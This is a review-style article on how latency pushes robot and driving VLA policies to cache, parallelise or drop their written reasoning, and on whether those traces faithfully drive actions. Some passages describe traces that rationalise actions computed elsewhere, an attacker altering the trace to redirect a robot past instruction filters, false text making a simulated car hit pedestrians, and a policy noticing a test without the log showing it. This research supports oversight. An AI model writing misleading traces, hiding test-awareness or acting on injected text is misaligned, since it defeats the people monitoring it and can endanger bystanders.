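# Latency pressure to compress, cache or drop reasoning in robot control policies

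## Robot policies that reason in words, and the time the words take

A robot control policy is the program that turns a robot's sensor readings into its next movement. Many research groups now build these policies from the kind of neural network that powers chatbots, and since 2024 some have trained the policy to write a short text before it moves, stating the task, the next step and where the objects are. The text often raises success on unfamiliar tasks, and people can read it. But a network writes text slowly, and a robot arm in mid-reach may need its next command within a fraction of a second. Developers have responded by reusing old text, running the reasoning in parallel with the controller, using the text only in training, or replacing the words with internal vectors. These changes make the policies faster, but they also affect how much of the robot's reasoning a person can read.

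### From camera image to movement

The networks in question are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and output robot actions. Developers usually start from a vision-language model, which has learned from internet data to answer questions about pictures, and train it further on recordings of robots that people steered. They hope its general knowledge carries over, so that a robot can pick up a watermelon even if no recording contains one.

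OpenVLA, an open-source model with seven billion parameters, uses the older method of turning words into motion. Its developers divided the range of each dimension of an action (how far the gripper should move sideways, for instance) into 256 bins and gave each bin a token, the unit in which a language model reads and writes. A complete action takes seven tokens, which the model produces by autoregressive decoding. It computes one token, adds it to its input, and runs again to get the next, so the runs cannot happen at the same time. Reading is much faster than writing because the network can process existing text in a single pass, which makes it worthwhile to reuse old reasoning.

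*VLALagBench* (2026) describes a design used in newer VLAs, in which a vision-language backbone encodes the images and the instruction, and a separate action expert turns the backbone's internal states into movement. The action expert typically starts from random noise and refines it over several rounds into a smooth series of actions, without generating any tokens.

Most current policies also predict an action chunk, a short sequence of actions, each time the model runs. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, and then the model runs again on a fresh camera image. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) explain in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* that executing a long stretch of each chunk makes the robot respond late to anything new, while executing a short stretch makes its motion jerky, because successive chunks may follow different strategies for the same task.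 Developers often compromise by executing about half the chunk.

### One step of embodied chain-of-thought

Language models solve many problems better when they write out intermediate steps first, a practice known as chain-of-thought. In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied it to VLAs by training a model of the OpenVLA type to write a fixed series of statements before the action tokens. In one example, the robot has to put a carrot in a red bowl and has already picked the carrot up. One step of the method then runs as follows.

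1. Task: the model restates the instruction.
2. Plan: it lists the stages, which are to move to the carrot, grasp it, move to the bowl and let go.
3. Subtask: it picks the stage that applies now. The gripper holds the carrot, so the stage is the move to the bowl.
4. Movement: it gives a direction. The bowl lies to the right of the robot, so the robot should move right.
5. Gripper and object locations: it writes the pixel position of the gripper, then the name and bounding box of every object in the scene.
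6. Action: it writes the seven action tokens, and the robot moves.

Then a new image arrives and the series starts again. The text from one step is a reasoning trace. "Embodied" refers to the later items in the list, which tie the plan to the image and the state of the arm. Ordinary chain-of-thought would stop at the subtask.

The researchers generated the training texts automatically by running an existing collection of robot recordings through a series of other models for seven days. One model described the scene, another drew boxes around the objects, and a script derived the movement phrase from where the arm went over the next four time steps. Gemini, Google's language model, then wrote a plan and a brief justification that fitted those movements. The policy therefore learned to produce explanations from examples that Gemini had written after the fact, for movements a human operator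 had chosen.

In 314 trials per method on a physical robot arm, embodied chain-of-thought raised the success rate from OpenVLA's 44% to 66% with the camera in its usual place, and from 30% to 64% with the camera elsewhere. The average gain was 28 points, with the same robot data. A variant that wrote only the plan and subtask, with no locations or movements, reached 48% in both settings, which suggests that much of the benefit came from the parts about the scene and the arm. The gain was uneven across tasks, and with the usual camera position, success at putting a mushroom into a tall cup fell from 80% to 30%.

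Zawalski and colleagues also found that people could steer the robot through its written reasoning. On the hardest tasks, where the policy alone succeeded 32% of the time, an operator could interrupt once per attempt with a correction, such as where the screwdriver really was. ChatGPT rewrote the reasoning trace to match, the policy continued from the corrected version, and success rose by a reported 48%. The researchers cautioned that the model's actions could still depart from its written plan.

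OpenVLA was the strongest open-source VLA of mid-2024, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much reasoning text would add to a current policy. Writing the full trace at every step was already too slow, so the main experiments kept the high-level parts of the trace fixed for five steps at a time. The headline figures for embodied chain-of-thought therefore come from a robot that acted partly on old reasoning at most steps. In a side test of 25 trials, this shortcut raised speed by 24%, with success at 72% against 63% for the full version. On so few trials, the difference in success amounts to about two attempts, so the test shows only that the shortcut did no obvious harm.

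Four test beds supply much of the evidence on this method and its successors.

- BridgeData V2 is a collection of 60,000 demonstrations in which people remotely operated a WidowX, a small robot arm; researchers train on it and then test on a physical arm of the same type, as Zawalski and colleagues did.
- LIBERO is a simulated benchmark of tabletop and kitchen tasks, with four standard suites of ten tasks each and a larger set of ninety. The standard suites are close to their ceiling: a policy without any reasoning reached 98.5% on them in a study by Lu, You and colleagues (2026), *TacitVLA*.
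- *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) disturbs the LIBERO tasks in seven ways (camera, starting position of the robot, wording of the instruction, lighting, background, sensor noise and layout), over 10,030 cases, and leaves far more room for policies to differ.
- SimplerEnv imitates real set-ups in simulation. The version in *ElegantVLA* (2026) covers tasks for the WidowX and for a Google robot. Zawalski and colleagues tried their model on the Google tasks and got more faulty traces than on photographs of the real robot, and no gain over OpenVLA.

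### Why the text dominates the time

OpenVLA writes 7 tokens per step. Embodied chain-of-thought raises that to 350, and the model has to write nearly all of them before it reaches the ones that move the arm. The list of objects is the longest item and can exceed 120 tokens, while a gripper command may need fewer than 20, according to *Fast ECoT* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The paper reports that the full procedure took about five seconds per step in LIBERO on an RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card.

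More recent measurements separate the time spent writing text from the time spent on everything else. *In-Context VLA* (2026) compares two policies on the same A100, a data-center processor. The policy that went straight to the action needed 73 ms per decision, or 13.6 decisions per second. The one that first wrote about 256 tokens needed 359 ms, or 2.8 decisions per second. In *CoTinyVLA* (2026), a model with fewer than a billion parameters, reasoning took 88% of the time in the first call, when the model also writes its plan. In later calls it kept the plan and wrote only about 26 tokens, but writing them still took 76% of the time.

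Token counts alone do not determine how late an action will be, though. Dividing time by tokens gives roughly 1 ms per token in *In-Context VLA* and roughly 40 ms in *CoTinyVLA*. *In-Context VLA* generates the longer text but has the shorter delay, so the difference must come mostly from the models, the hardware and the software that runs them. A delay reported by one group is therefore a poor guide to the delay on another group's robot. Comparisons are more reliable when they switch the text on and off within one set-up.

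### The budget for one call

Lu and colleagues made such a comparison, and their terms are convenient for the whole subject. Latency is the time from an observation until the action computed from it is ready. For a policy that writes before it acts, it has two parts:

latency = T_action + T_reason

T_action covers encoding the images, reading the prompt and computing the action chunk. T_reason covers writing the trace and feeding it to the action expert. A policy that writes no trace has only T_action. The latency is compared with the execution window, which is the time the robot spends carrying out the current chunk before the next one is due. This window equals the number of actions executed per call divided by the number executed per second.

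In LIBERO the robot executed five actions per call at 20 actions per second, so the window was 250 ms. On an NVIDIA H100, a data-center processor, the policy without text had its action ready after 147 ms, with about 100 ms to spare. The policy with text needed 149 ms for the action path and 345 ms for the reasoning. Its action was ready after 495 ms (the parts are rounded), about 245 ms after the window ended.

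The length of the window is partly a design choice. The LIBERO policies predicted ten actions per call and used five. Had the robot executed all ten, the window would have doubled to 500 ms and the policy with text would just have fitted. But the robot would have reacted more slowly. If the model computes each chunk while the previous one runs, the last of those ten actions would rest on a camera image almost a second old. Short texts and long chunks make the deadline easy to meet. In a counting task where the model wrote only the name of the next subtask, the same researchers measured 220 ms in total against a window of 800 ms. In their driving simulator, which needed a new trajectory every 100 ms, the policy took 127 ms without text and 269 ms with it, so it missed the deadline either way.

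An H100 is also a powerful GPU for a robot. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) gives control rates for a less powerful RTX 4090. On that card, the policy with embodied chain-of-thought ran at 0.3 to 0.5 Hz, or one action every two to three seconds, while the same architecture without reasoning ran at 3 to 4 Hz. Moving the reasoning policy to an H100 and compiling it to use faster, lower-precision arithmetic raised its rate to 1 to 1.2 Hz. The paper's summary reports a threefold speed-up from leaving out the text, but this compares the compiled H100 version with text to the uncompiled RTX 4090 version without it. When both run on the RTX 4090, the policy without text is six to thirteen times as fast.

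### What a late action does to a moving robot

When a chunk runs out before the next one is ready, the robot has nothing to execute. Many systems run synchronously, so the robot finishes its chunk, stops, and waits while the model computes. With the LIBERO timings, a synchronous robot would repeatedly move for a quarter of a second and then stand still for half a second. The pauses waste time and, as Black and colleagues point out, also alter the dynamics of the arm, so the policy has to control a stop-and-go motion that its training recordings did not contain. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) likewise attributes jerky transitions and longer execution times to synchronous operation.

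The alternative is to work asynchronously, computing the next chunk while the current one runs. The LIBERO policy without text would then keep the arm moving continuously, while the policy with text would still leave a gap of about 245 ms in every cycle. But asynchronous operation bases the new chunk on an observation from before the robot's latest moves. Black and colleagues illustrate the problem with an arm approaching an obstacle. The current chunk takes the arm over the top, but the model generates a path underneath from a slightly earlier image. That path becomes available seven control steps later, when the arm is already moving up. Switching to it then causes a violent jerk. Averaging the two paths reduces the jerk but produces poor actions, because the path between them leads toward the obstacle.

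Meanwhile the surroundings change too. If a cup slides or a person's hand moves away, an action chosen from the earlier image can be wrong by the time the robot carries it out. Black and colleagues describe the stakes as the difference between handing over a coffee and spilling it.

Policies that don't reason in words also face delays. The VLA π0 is meant to produce 50 actions per second, or one every 20 ms, but on an RTX 4090 it takes 46 ms to process its input before it begins to compute an action. Engineers have ways to handle delays of this size. Black and colleagues' method holds fixed the actions that the robot will execute during the delay and fits the rest of the new chunk to them. With it, a robot lit a match despite delays of more than 300 ms. But the method requires the delay to take up no more than half of the chunk. In those trials a chunk spanned about a second; in LIBERO it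 spans 500 ms, so the limit is 250 ms. A reasoning trace that takes 345 ms exceeds that limit by itself, and one that takes two seconds outlasts the entire chunk, so the method can't hide either delay.

It is harder to say how much this lowers success rates in practice, because the usual benchmarks do not measure it. Simulators normally pause while the model computes, as *Reflex* (2026) notes in presenting a benchmark that keeps the clock running. *RAVEL* (2026) acknowledges that latency has no effect on the outcome in its own paused simulations. The 250 ms budget in LIBERO was therefore not enforced, and the policy with text exceeded it on every call with no effect on its score. A success rate from a paused simulator shows what a policy can do when its computation time does not count, which helps a slow reasoning policy more than a fast one. *VLALagBench* also finds that existing benchmarks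 offer limited insight into how latency affects success.

### Four ways around the wait

In embodied chain-of-thought, the reasoning text is on what *Leap-VLA* (2026) calls the "inference critical path", the computation that must finish before the robot can act. Developers have tried four ways to shorten the text or take it off that path. Some reuse parts of an earlier trace, such as the plan, and have the model write only what is likely to have changed. Some run the reasoning alongside a faster controller, which acts on the latest text while the model works on the next. Others use the text only in training, so the model learns to predict it but can go straight to the action when controlling a robot. Others make the reasoning latent, carrying the intermediate steps in continuous internal vectors that a person cannot read as text.

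## What a written trace tells an observer, and whether the robot acts on it

A person who reads a robot's reasoning usually wants to know what the robot will do next and why. The four ways around the wait put this at risk at different points. So does a policy that writes a complete trace at every step but takes its actions from somewhere else. Four questions help to tell these cases apart:

1. Does the trace exist when the robot acts?
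2. Does it describe the current scene?
3. Did the action computation read it, and did the content make a difference?
4. Can a person read it?

In an invented example, a robot is putting a mug in a drawer. The gripper holds the mug over the open drawer, and the latest trace is "The drawer is open and empty. Lower the mug into the drawer." Then a person's hand enters the drawer. A supervisor would like the robot to write a new trace that mentions the hand, and to stop its arm because of that trace.

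If the policy learned from reasoning text in training but no longer writes any, the supervisor has nothing to read. If it reuses a trace from a second earlier, the supervisor reads that the drawer is empty when there is now a hand in it. If it reasons in internal vectors, they may well encode the hand, but nobody can see that by looking at them. A policy can also write a correct trace that doesn't affect the action, which is harder to notice. It writes "There is a hand in the drawer, so stop" and the arm stops, but the arm would have stopped whatever the text was, because the camera image also feeds into the action. A supervisor who relies on that trace has no protection if the policy writes "stop" and the arm keeps going.

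An engineer can answer most of these questions from the system's design and the time stamps in its log, but needs an experiment to find out whether the content of the trace affects the action.

### Reasoning that helps and reasoning that explains

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning functional if it improves task performance and faithful if it reflects the process by which the policy chose its action. Reasoning can be one without the other. The 28-point gain that Zawalski and colleagues measured shows that their robot's reasoning was functional, but not that the robot moved for the reasons it wrote down.

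The definition of faithfulness rests on an intervention. Suppose a driving policy writes its trace in three steps: a description of the scene, a justification, and a decision such as "keep lane". Someone overwrites one step, and the policy continues from there. Call the overwritten step z′ₖ, the observation o, the action a, and the last step of the trace z_K. The policy is faithful if

p(a | do(zₖ = z′ₖ), o, z₁ … zₖ₋₁) = E[ p(a | z_K) ]

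The left side is the probability of an action after the overwriting ("do" marks a value set by hand). The right side is the probability of the same action given only the last step of the trace, averaged over the ways the trace might continue from z′ₖ. The observation appears on the left but not on the right, so it can influence the action only through the words. If someone changes "keep lane" to "turn right", the car has to turn right, even when going straight would fit the camera image better.

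Few useful policies could fully meet this condition. "Lower the mug into the drawer" does not give the drawer's position to the centimeter, so an arm that did not use the image would miss. Most experiments therefore test the weaker condition that changing the text moves the action in the direction the new text describes.

Because the full condition is impractical to train for, Foutter and colleagues check for agreement instead. They compare five pairs: the image and the scene description, the description and the justification, the justification and the decision, the decision and the car's path, and the justification and the car's path. A faithful policy would pass all five checks, but an unfaithful one can pass them too. If the image of a hand leads the policy to write "stop" through one computation and halt the arm through a separate one, the text and the movement will agree on every run,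 although neither depends on the other. The trace is then a rationalization, a plausible account of an action that the policy computed some other way. An action-faithfulness score or a runtime check of plan against action has the same limit if it only compares text and movement.

The researchers also tested whether better driving accompanies better reasoning. They compared versions of Alpamayo, a driving VLA from NVIDIA, from before and after reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). For 200 scenes, an annotator judged whether the two versions' reasoning traces differed and whether each was grounded in the scene. The researchers then checked which version had predicted a path closer to the recorded one. Sideways accuracy improved most reliably where the annotator preferred the newer reasoning, but it also improved where both traces were equally ungrounded and where the older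 reasoning was better. When the two traces were of similar quality, accuracy along the road improved about as much with ungrounded reasoning as with grounded reasoning. The researchers call the link inconclusive, and 200 scenes spread over six categories are too few to support a much stronger conclusion.

They then trained a policy to keep its traces consistent. Their critic, a four-billion-parameter model called Pinocchio, judges each of the five pairs. It was trained on traces that Gemini had labeled. In an earlier trial, Gemini's labels had matched the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair. During reinforcement learning, they rewarded the policy both for an accurate path and for a trace that Pinocchio rated as consistent.

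On about 20,000 scenes from German roads, 61.4% of this policy's outputs were consistent throughout, compared with 43.4% for a policy rewarded only for accuracy and 57.5% for one rewarded by a general model that compared its reasoning with reference reasoning. This policy's average path error was 4.32 m, slightly worse than the accuracy-only policy's 4.17 m. Gemini both labeled the training data and scored the results, so the policy may have partly learned what Gemini accepts.

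Another test used 66 scenes into which the researchers had painted hazards such as a fire or a falling cyclist. The policy trained with Pinocchio both recognized and reacted to the hazard in 7.6% of the scenes (about five), compared with 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo 1.5. The paper presents this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is about two scenes, and all the policies failed on nearly all the hazards.

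### Driving models whose text matches, and driving models whose text matters

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) found a clear case of written reasoning that matched a model's driving without influencing it. They compared what driving VLAs wrote about speeding up or slowing down with the speeds the models then commanded, then replaced the text to see whether the driving changed. Agreement was highest for ORION, a model that writes its reasoning as answers to three rounds of questions. It ranged from 74% to 100%, depending on the situation and the distance to the obstacle.

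Replacing ORION's written trace changed the path it predicted, but the meaning of the new text made no difference. When the researchers took a trace that ORION had written while braking and inserted it on an empty road, the predicted path became shorter at 81.9% of time steps. When they shuffled the words of that trace into nonsense, the path became shorter at 81.4% of steps. A text that only repeated the word "depicts" shortened it at 90.4% of steps, and by nearly twice the distance.

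Alpamayo 1.5 showed the opposite pattern. Its text often did not match its speed near an obstacle, partly because the car had already slowed to a crawl while the text still called for braking. Yet the text could control the car. On an empty road, a fabricated trace about a car ahead left the vehicle 20.1 m behind its usual position after 5.9 seconds. The researchers also placed obstacles in the simulated road and inserted text that described the road as clear. The car then hit a pedestrian near the curb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the center in three of four. The false text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. Without the false text, Alpamayo stopped every time.

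These simulated streets look different from the real footage Alpamayo was trained on. Nguyen and colleagues expect that this weakened its vision and gave the text more influence, so they treat the effect sizes as upper bounds. Alpamayo R1, an earlier version, responded three to five times less to the inserted text. The researchers attribute version 1.5's greater response to reinforcement learning that rewarded agreement between text and action, though that version also had a stronger backbone and more training data.

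Results on real footage give weaker evidence that the text affects the driving. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) reversed the decision in a trace, such as from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. Their strongest edit moved Alpamayo 1.5's path 19.46% as far as blanking its cameras did. They interpret this as weak coupling, but blanking the cameras is a drastic comparison, and the same edit moved the end of the path about 2.1 m more than a paraphrase did, over half the width of a typical lane. ORION and another model, AutoVLA, reacted more strongly when the researchers deleted the text or replaced it with filler than when they changed its meaning.

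Manalu and colleagues also looked at unedited traces that named a direction. AutoVLA's path ended on the named side in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset, so its traces, too, agree closely with its paths but have little influence on them. Alpamayo 1.5's path did so in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. That figure may exaggerate the mismatch, because the test checks only which side the path ends on. A car that nudges left around a truck can still finish to the right of its starting line if the road bends right. In a third test, the researchers erased an object that the trace had named from the images. The models' new traces left out the object, but the new paths did not always match the maneuver those traces described. In the mug example, the trace would start to mention the hand while the arm kept lowering the mug.

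Most of these findings are consistent with the text influencing Alpamayo 1.5 when the images are ambiguous but not when they are clear. The exception is a single scene in *CausalDriveBench* (2026), where contradictory rationales left the model's path unchanged whichever inputs the researchers masked. One scene is weak evidence against the larger studies, but it is a reason not to assume that the text has influence in every situation.

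A robot that acts on its written reasoning also acts on the errors in it, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as a tradeoff between faithfulness and robustness. If the robot with the mug wrongly writes "the drawer is empty" and acts on that text, its arm will press the mug onto the hand. If the text doesn't affect its actions, the arm may stop in time, but an observer can't use the text to predict what it will do.

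### Correcting the trace while the robot runs

If actions depend on the trace, a system that spots and repairs bad reasoning could prevent bad actions. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) split this idea into two properties. Correctability is whether a monitor can detect unreliable reasoning and improve it while the model is still writing. Actionability is whether the correction changes the robot's behavior in the intended direction.

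The TRUST method uses a separate model that receives the camera images and the text written so far. After each token, this model estimates the probability that the finished trace will be correct, meaning that its claims fit the images and the behavior it proposes is appropriate. If the estimate falls below a threshold, TRUST takes the ten most likely next tokens, scores how promising the trace would be with each one added, and raises the odds of the better ones. TRUST does not change the policy's weights or need access to them.

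On Alpamayo 1.5, the share of correct traces rose from 75.9% to 90.0%, with Claude Opus 5 as the judge. GPT-5.6 Sol judged a sample of 100 scenes more strictly, but the gain was similar, from 67.8% to 79.5%. TRUST corrected 76.1% of the incorrect traces and made 5.6% of the correct ones incorrect.

The driving also improved. On a hard subset of 300 simulated clips, the collision rate fell from 15.33% to 10.67% (from 46 clips to 32). On all 888 clips it fell only from 16.22% to 15.32%, which could be chance. The hard subset was made up of clips where the uncorrected policy had strayed more than 30 m from the recorded path, and clips picked for a bad run tend to look better on any second run. But a rival method that used the same scoring model to choose the best of four finished traces still had a collision rate of 15.33% on the same clips, which makes it more likely that the corrections had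 a real effect.

The researchers also counted statements about braking on the hard subset. With TRUST, the count rose from 2,701 to 6,066, and the total speed lost in the second after these statements rose from 8.4 to 24.0 m/s. If those totals are simple sums, the average slowdown was about 0.004 m/s per statement, so the collision rate is better evidence that the text had an effect.

The second policy in the study, DeepThinkVLA, controls a robot arm and writes a new trace before every chunk of ten actions. Its reasoning was just as correctable. Correction raised the accuracy of claims about whether the gripper held something from 69.3% to 90.2%, and of claims about what to do next from 68.8% to 85.9%. But over 1,509 episodes of LIBERO-Plus, task success went from 78.86% to 78.26%. The corrections did change the robot's movements, turning 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures.

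To find out why, Karnik and colleagues compared what the policy wrote about grasping or releasing with what the gripper did during the next chunk. The fingers moved as stated in 9.0% of cases, moved the other way in 14.9%, and did not move noticeably in 76.1%. Some of the cases without movement may not contradict the trace, since it can mention a grasp while the arm is still on its way to the object. The opposite movements are harder to explain. After the policy wrote that it would release, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

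They also replaced the entire trace in 100 episodes. Success was 86% with the policy's own text, 89% with correct text, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text at all. When they inverted the action, writing "release" for "grasp", success was also 91%. With so few episodes, these figures are statistically indistinguishable, and the test could have missed a true effect of up to about ten points. Still, the results give no sign that correct reasoning helped this policy more than gibberish did.

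TRUST also adds delay. With it, Alpamayo took 2.272 seconds per step on an H100, about 81% more than without it, and DeepThinkVLA took 4.402 seconds per step on an A100. At the 20 actions per second that Lu and colleagues used in LIBERO, a chunk of ten actions lasts half a second, so DeepThinkVLA's arm would spend almost nine times as long waiting as moving, and a hand could enter and leave the drawer between two traces.

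### What the arm does take from its text

DeepThinkVLA does respond to one kind of edit. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) swapped the names of objects in either the instruction or the trace, so that "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box", for example. They ran the main test on LIBERO-Goal, a suite of ten tasks set in the same scene. The robot can't tell from the camera image which task to do, so it has to get the goal from words.

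| Instruction | Trace | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The policy's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | The policy's own, with object names swapped | 76.5% |
| Object names swapped | The policy's own, written from the swapped instruction | 11.5% |
| Object names swapped | The trace it would write for the correct instruction | 59.3% |

When the instruction was wrong, inserting the correct trace raised success by 47.8 points and helped on all ten tasks, so the trace must have added something the image had not already settled. Success still ended up 38 points below its normal level, while Trinh and colleagues had predicted before the run that it would be 5 to 15 points below. The wrong instruction may have kept some influence, or the conflict between the instruction and the trace may have done harm. The method of inserting the trace also duplicated the markers around it, and the researchers did not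 measure how that alone affects success.

Performance fell by 20.8 points when the instruction was correct but the trace was corrupted. The researchers watched five of these episodes, all with the stove task. In both failures, the trace named the cream cheese, which was in the scene, and the arm moved toward it. In the three successes, the trace named an object that was absent, such as a carton of milk. Five episodes can only suggest a pattern, but it is plausible that a wrong name does the most damage when the robot can find the object it refers to.

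This seems to contradict the substitution test by Karnik and colleagues, in which changing the identity of objects in the trace did not measurably harm the same policy. The tasks probably explain part of the difference. In the earlier measurements by Trinh and colleagues, swapping object names reduced performance by only 3.2 to 6.2 points on the three LIBERO suites where the scene or the type of task largely determines the goal, and a test with 100 episodes could easily miss a loss that small. The type of edit also matters. According to Karnik and colleagues' summary of the work on altered traces, the actions are sensitive to object names but not to sentence order, spatial terms or whether the words make sense.

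DeepThinkVLA seems to use its trace mainly to choose which object to handle when nothing else determines the choice. It seems to get other information, including whether the gripper is holding anything, from elsewhere. A supervisor could redirect such a robot from the mug to a bowl by editing the trace. Trying to stop it by inserting "there is a hand in the drawer" would be much less certain to work, because the hand is not the object of the task.

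Zawalski and colleagues' policy may have made wider use of its text, since an operator's corrections to the trace greatly improved its performance on the hardest tasks. Researchers therefore have to test, for each policy and each kind of statement, whether people can steer the robot through its trace. Where they can, an attacker able to change the text between the reasoning and the action could also redirect the robot without touching the instruction. The usual safeguards, such as instruction filters, do not check the trace.

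### The trace has only the fields that its scheme provides

Even a trace that fully determines the action can omit what a supervisor most needs to know. Robot policies learn to write traces from annotated examples that follow a template. The template that Zawalski and colleagues used includes a list of objects, where a hand in the drawer would appear if the detector that prepared the training data labeled hands, but it has no field for danger to a person.

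Foutter and colleagues' driving scheme has seven fields: the scene, the objective, a decision about speed, a decision about sideways movement, a justification for each decision, and a joint justification for the whole maneuver. The policy's trace contains only the scene, the two decisions and the joint justification. Each decision comes from a closed list. The speed options include stopping at a signal, yielding, following the car ahead and holding a set speed, and the sideways options include turns, lane changes and staying in lane. If the real reason for slowing down is not on the list, the policy has to pick a different entry.

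Gemini filled in these fields after seeing the car's path over the next six seconds and a chart of its speed. Gemini's instructions forbade mentioning either in the joint justification, which had to explain the maneuver from the scene and the objective. The policy therefore learns from explanations that present an already known outcome as following from the scene. The training texts for embodied chain-of-thought have a similar origin. Such examples teach a policy what a good reason looks like, but they don't record how any policy arrived at an action.

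The form matters most for reasoning that nobody thought to ask for. People who monitor chatbots look for text in which the model considers whether it is being tested or watched, because tests are worthless if a model behaves well only under observation. None of the seven driving fields is meant for such reasoning, and the robot arm's form has no field for it either. A policy could still write it in the free-text scene and justification fields, but the examples it is trained on are about roads and maneuvers, so it will tend to write about those. This is an inference from the fields, and no experiment has yet tested it. If it is right, a robot policy that detected signs of a test would most likely still write about lanes and traffic lights, so a log with no mention of testing would be very weak evidence that the policy had detected nothing.

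## Caching earlier reasoning and generating its parts in parallel

While a robot carries a mug to a drawer, its position changes at every step but its plan hardly changes. Duan and colleagues measured this in 1,110 episodes from the Bridge recordings. For each part of the reasoning trace, they computed the update ratio, the share of the text that differs from the same part one step earlier. The plan's update ratio was 8.4%. A policy that writes its plan from scratch at every step therefore spends most of that time rewriting text from the previous step.

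Other parts are less stable. The list of visible objects has a high update ratio, probably because the bounding boxes shift as the arm moves things and blocks the view. It is also the longest part, so it takes the most time to generate. Even a part with a low average update ratio can change in important ways. If a plan stays the same for forty steps and then changes completely, its update ratio is about 2%, but the old plan is wrong just when something has happened. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on part of the reasoning staying stable over short periods.

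### Writing every part at once

The method, Fast ECoT, runs an existing embodied chain-of-thought policy in a different order, without retraining it. In the original order, each part of the trace depends on the parts before it. Call the encoded image and instruction at step t c(t), and part i of the trace rᵢ(t). The model samples

rᵢ(t) ~ P( rᵢ | c(t), r₁(t) … rᵢ₋₁(t) )

for each of the N parts in turn, and then the action as part N + 1. Fast ECoT takes the earlier parts from the previous step instead:

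rᵢ(t) ~ P( rᵢ | c(t), r₁(t−1) … rᵢ₋₁(t−1) )

The model no longer has to finish one part of a step before starting another, so it can generate all the parts in parallel.

1. The model encodes the new camera image and the instruction.
2. For each part, the program sets up a separate text that begins with the old parts that come before it. The text for the subtask begins with the old task and plan, and the text for the action begins with the entire old trace.
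3. The model extends all these texts side by side, adding one token to each per run.
4. When every part is complete, the program stores the new trace for the next step and sends the action to the robot.

Generating several parts of the reasoning together takes little extra time, because much of the time per token is spent loading the model's weights from memory, and one load serves all the parts. The parts differ greatly in length, so Fast ECoT uses continuous batching, a technique from chatbot servers. Each part leaves the batch as soon as it is finished, freeing its place while the longer ones continue.

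When the parts of the reasoning are generated in parallel, the time for a step depends on the longest part instead of the sum of the parts. The reasoning has about 350 tokens in total, and the longest part, the object list, has about 120, so the speed-up could reach roughly threefold.

An asynchronous variant also lets the robot act without waiting for the rest of the text. The action has only seven tokens, so the model finishes decoding it long before the object list. The scheduler sends the action to the robot immediately, and the model generates the remaining text in the background.

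Fast ECoT still rewrites every part of its reasoning at every step, using the old text only as context. Zawalski and colleagues' five-step shortcut instead keeps the old high-level text word for word. *Act, Think or Abstain* (2026) criticizes Fast ECoT's reasoning at every step as wasteful for trivial tasks.

### The action reads older text than the log shows

Lu and colleagues describe Fast ECoT as reusing a "potentially stale chain". A trace is stale if the model generated it from an earlier observation than the one the robot is acting on. Fast ECoT bases every action after the first on a stale trace and the current image. The mug example shows how stale traces affect a log.

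| Step | Camera image | Text the action reads | Text the model writes meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty drawer | An earlier trace | "The drawer is open and empty. Lower the mug into the drawer." |
| 2 | Hand in the drawer | "The drawer is open and empty. Lower the mug into the drawer." | "There is a hand in the drawer. Stop." |
| 3 | Drawer empty again | "There is a hand in the drawer. Stop." | "The drawer is open and empty. Lower the mug into the drawer." |

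At step 2 the image and the old text conflict. If the policy follows the text, the arm goes down. The log then has a warning and a downward movement with the same time stamp, although the warning did not exist when the model began computing the action. A reader would wrongly conclude that the robot noticed the hand, decided to stop and lowered the mug anyway. At step 3 the reverse happens, and the arm stops beside a text that tells it to move.

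In the original order, the model finishes the reasoning text before it starts on the action. If it writes "Stop" and the arm then moves down, the policy has departed from its written reasoning. With Fast ECoT, a reader who matches text and action by time stamp can't tell whether the policy is ignoring its reasoning or following it a step late. Engineers could fix this by recording, with each action, which reasoning trace the model used to compute it.

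The parts of a single trace can also disagree. At step 2 the model writes the subtask from the new image and the old plan, so the trace might list a hand among the objects and still give "lower the mug" as the subtask. Duan and colleagues published some examples with this type of contradiction. In one, from LIBERO, the subtask is to rotate clockwise but the movement is to rotate counterclockwise. The caption labels it only as embodied chain-of-thought, so parallel generation may not be the cause.

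### Faster actions, with mixed effects on success

The June 2025 version of the paper reports tests of Fast ECoT in LIBERO and on a physical robot doing household tasks, such as putting a banana on a plate. Each method had 180 trials on the physical robot, with the model running on an RTX 4090.

| Method | Success in LIBERO | Latency in LIBERO | Success on the robot | Latency on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
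| Original order | 70.3% | 4,997 ms | 64.0% | 5,556 ms |
| Parallel | 80.0% | 2,156 ms | 63.3% | 2,479 ms |
| Parallel and asynchronous | 77.5% | 686 ms | 70.0% | 716 ms |

The asynchronous variant is 7.3 times as fast as the original in LIBERO and 7.8 times as fast on the robot. The paper's conclusion gives "up to 7.5×", while its abstract gives 7.5%, evidently a mistake. At 716 ms per action, the robot still gets only about 1.4 actions per second, less than half the rate that Chen and colleagues measured without text on the same type of card. The delay also varies widely, with a reported spread of 529 ms around the mean, so some actions probably take well over a second.

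The sevenfold speed-up applies to reactions that come directly from the image, and the gain is smaller for information that the robot gets only through its text. In the original order, the robot has an action that accounts for the hand about 5 seconds after the camera captures it. In the parallel variant, the model takes 2.2 seconds to write the warning and another 2.2 seconds to compute an action based on it, for a total of about 4.3 seconds. If the text takes equally long in the asynchronous variant, the total is around 3 seconds.

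Surprisingly, success in LIBERO rose by almost ten points when the policy based its actions on older reasoning text. Faster reactions probably don't explain this, because the simulator normally waits for the model. Perhaps the older text gives the policy a steadier context, or the policy relies less on text that contains errors. The results don't directly support either explanation.

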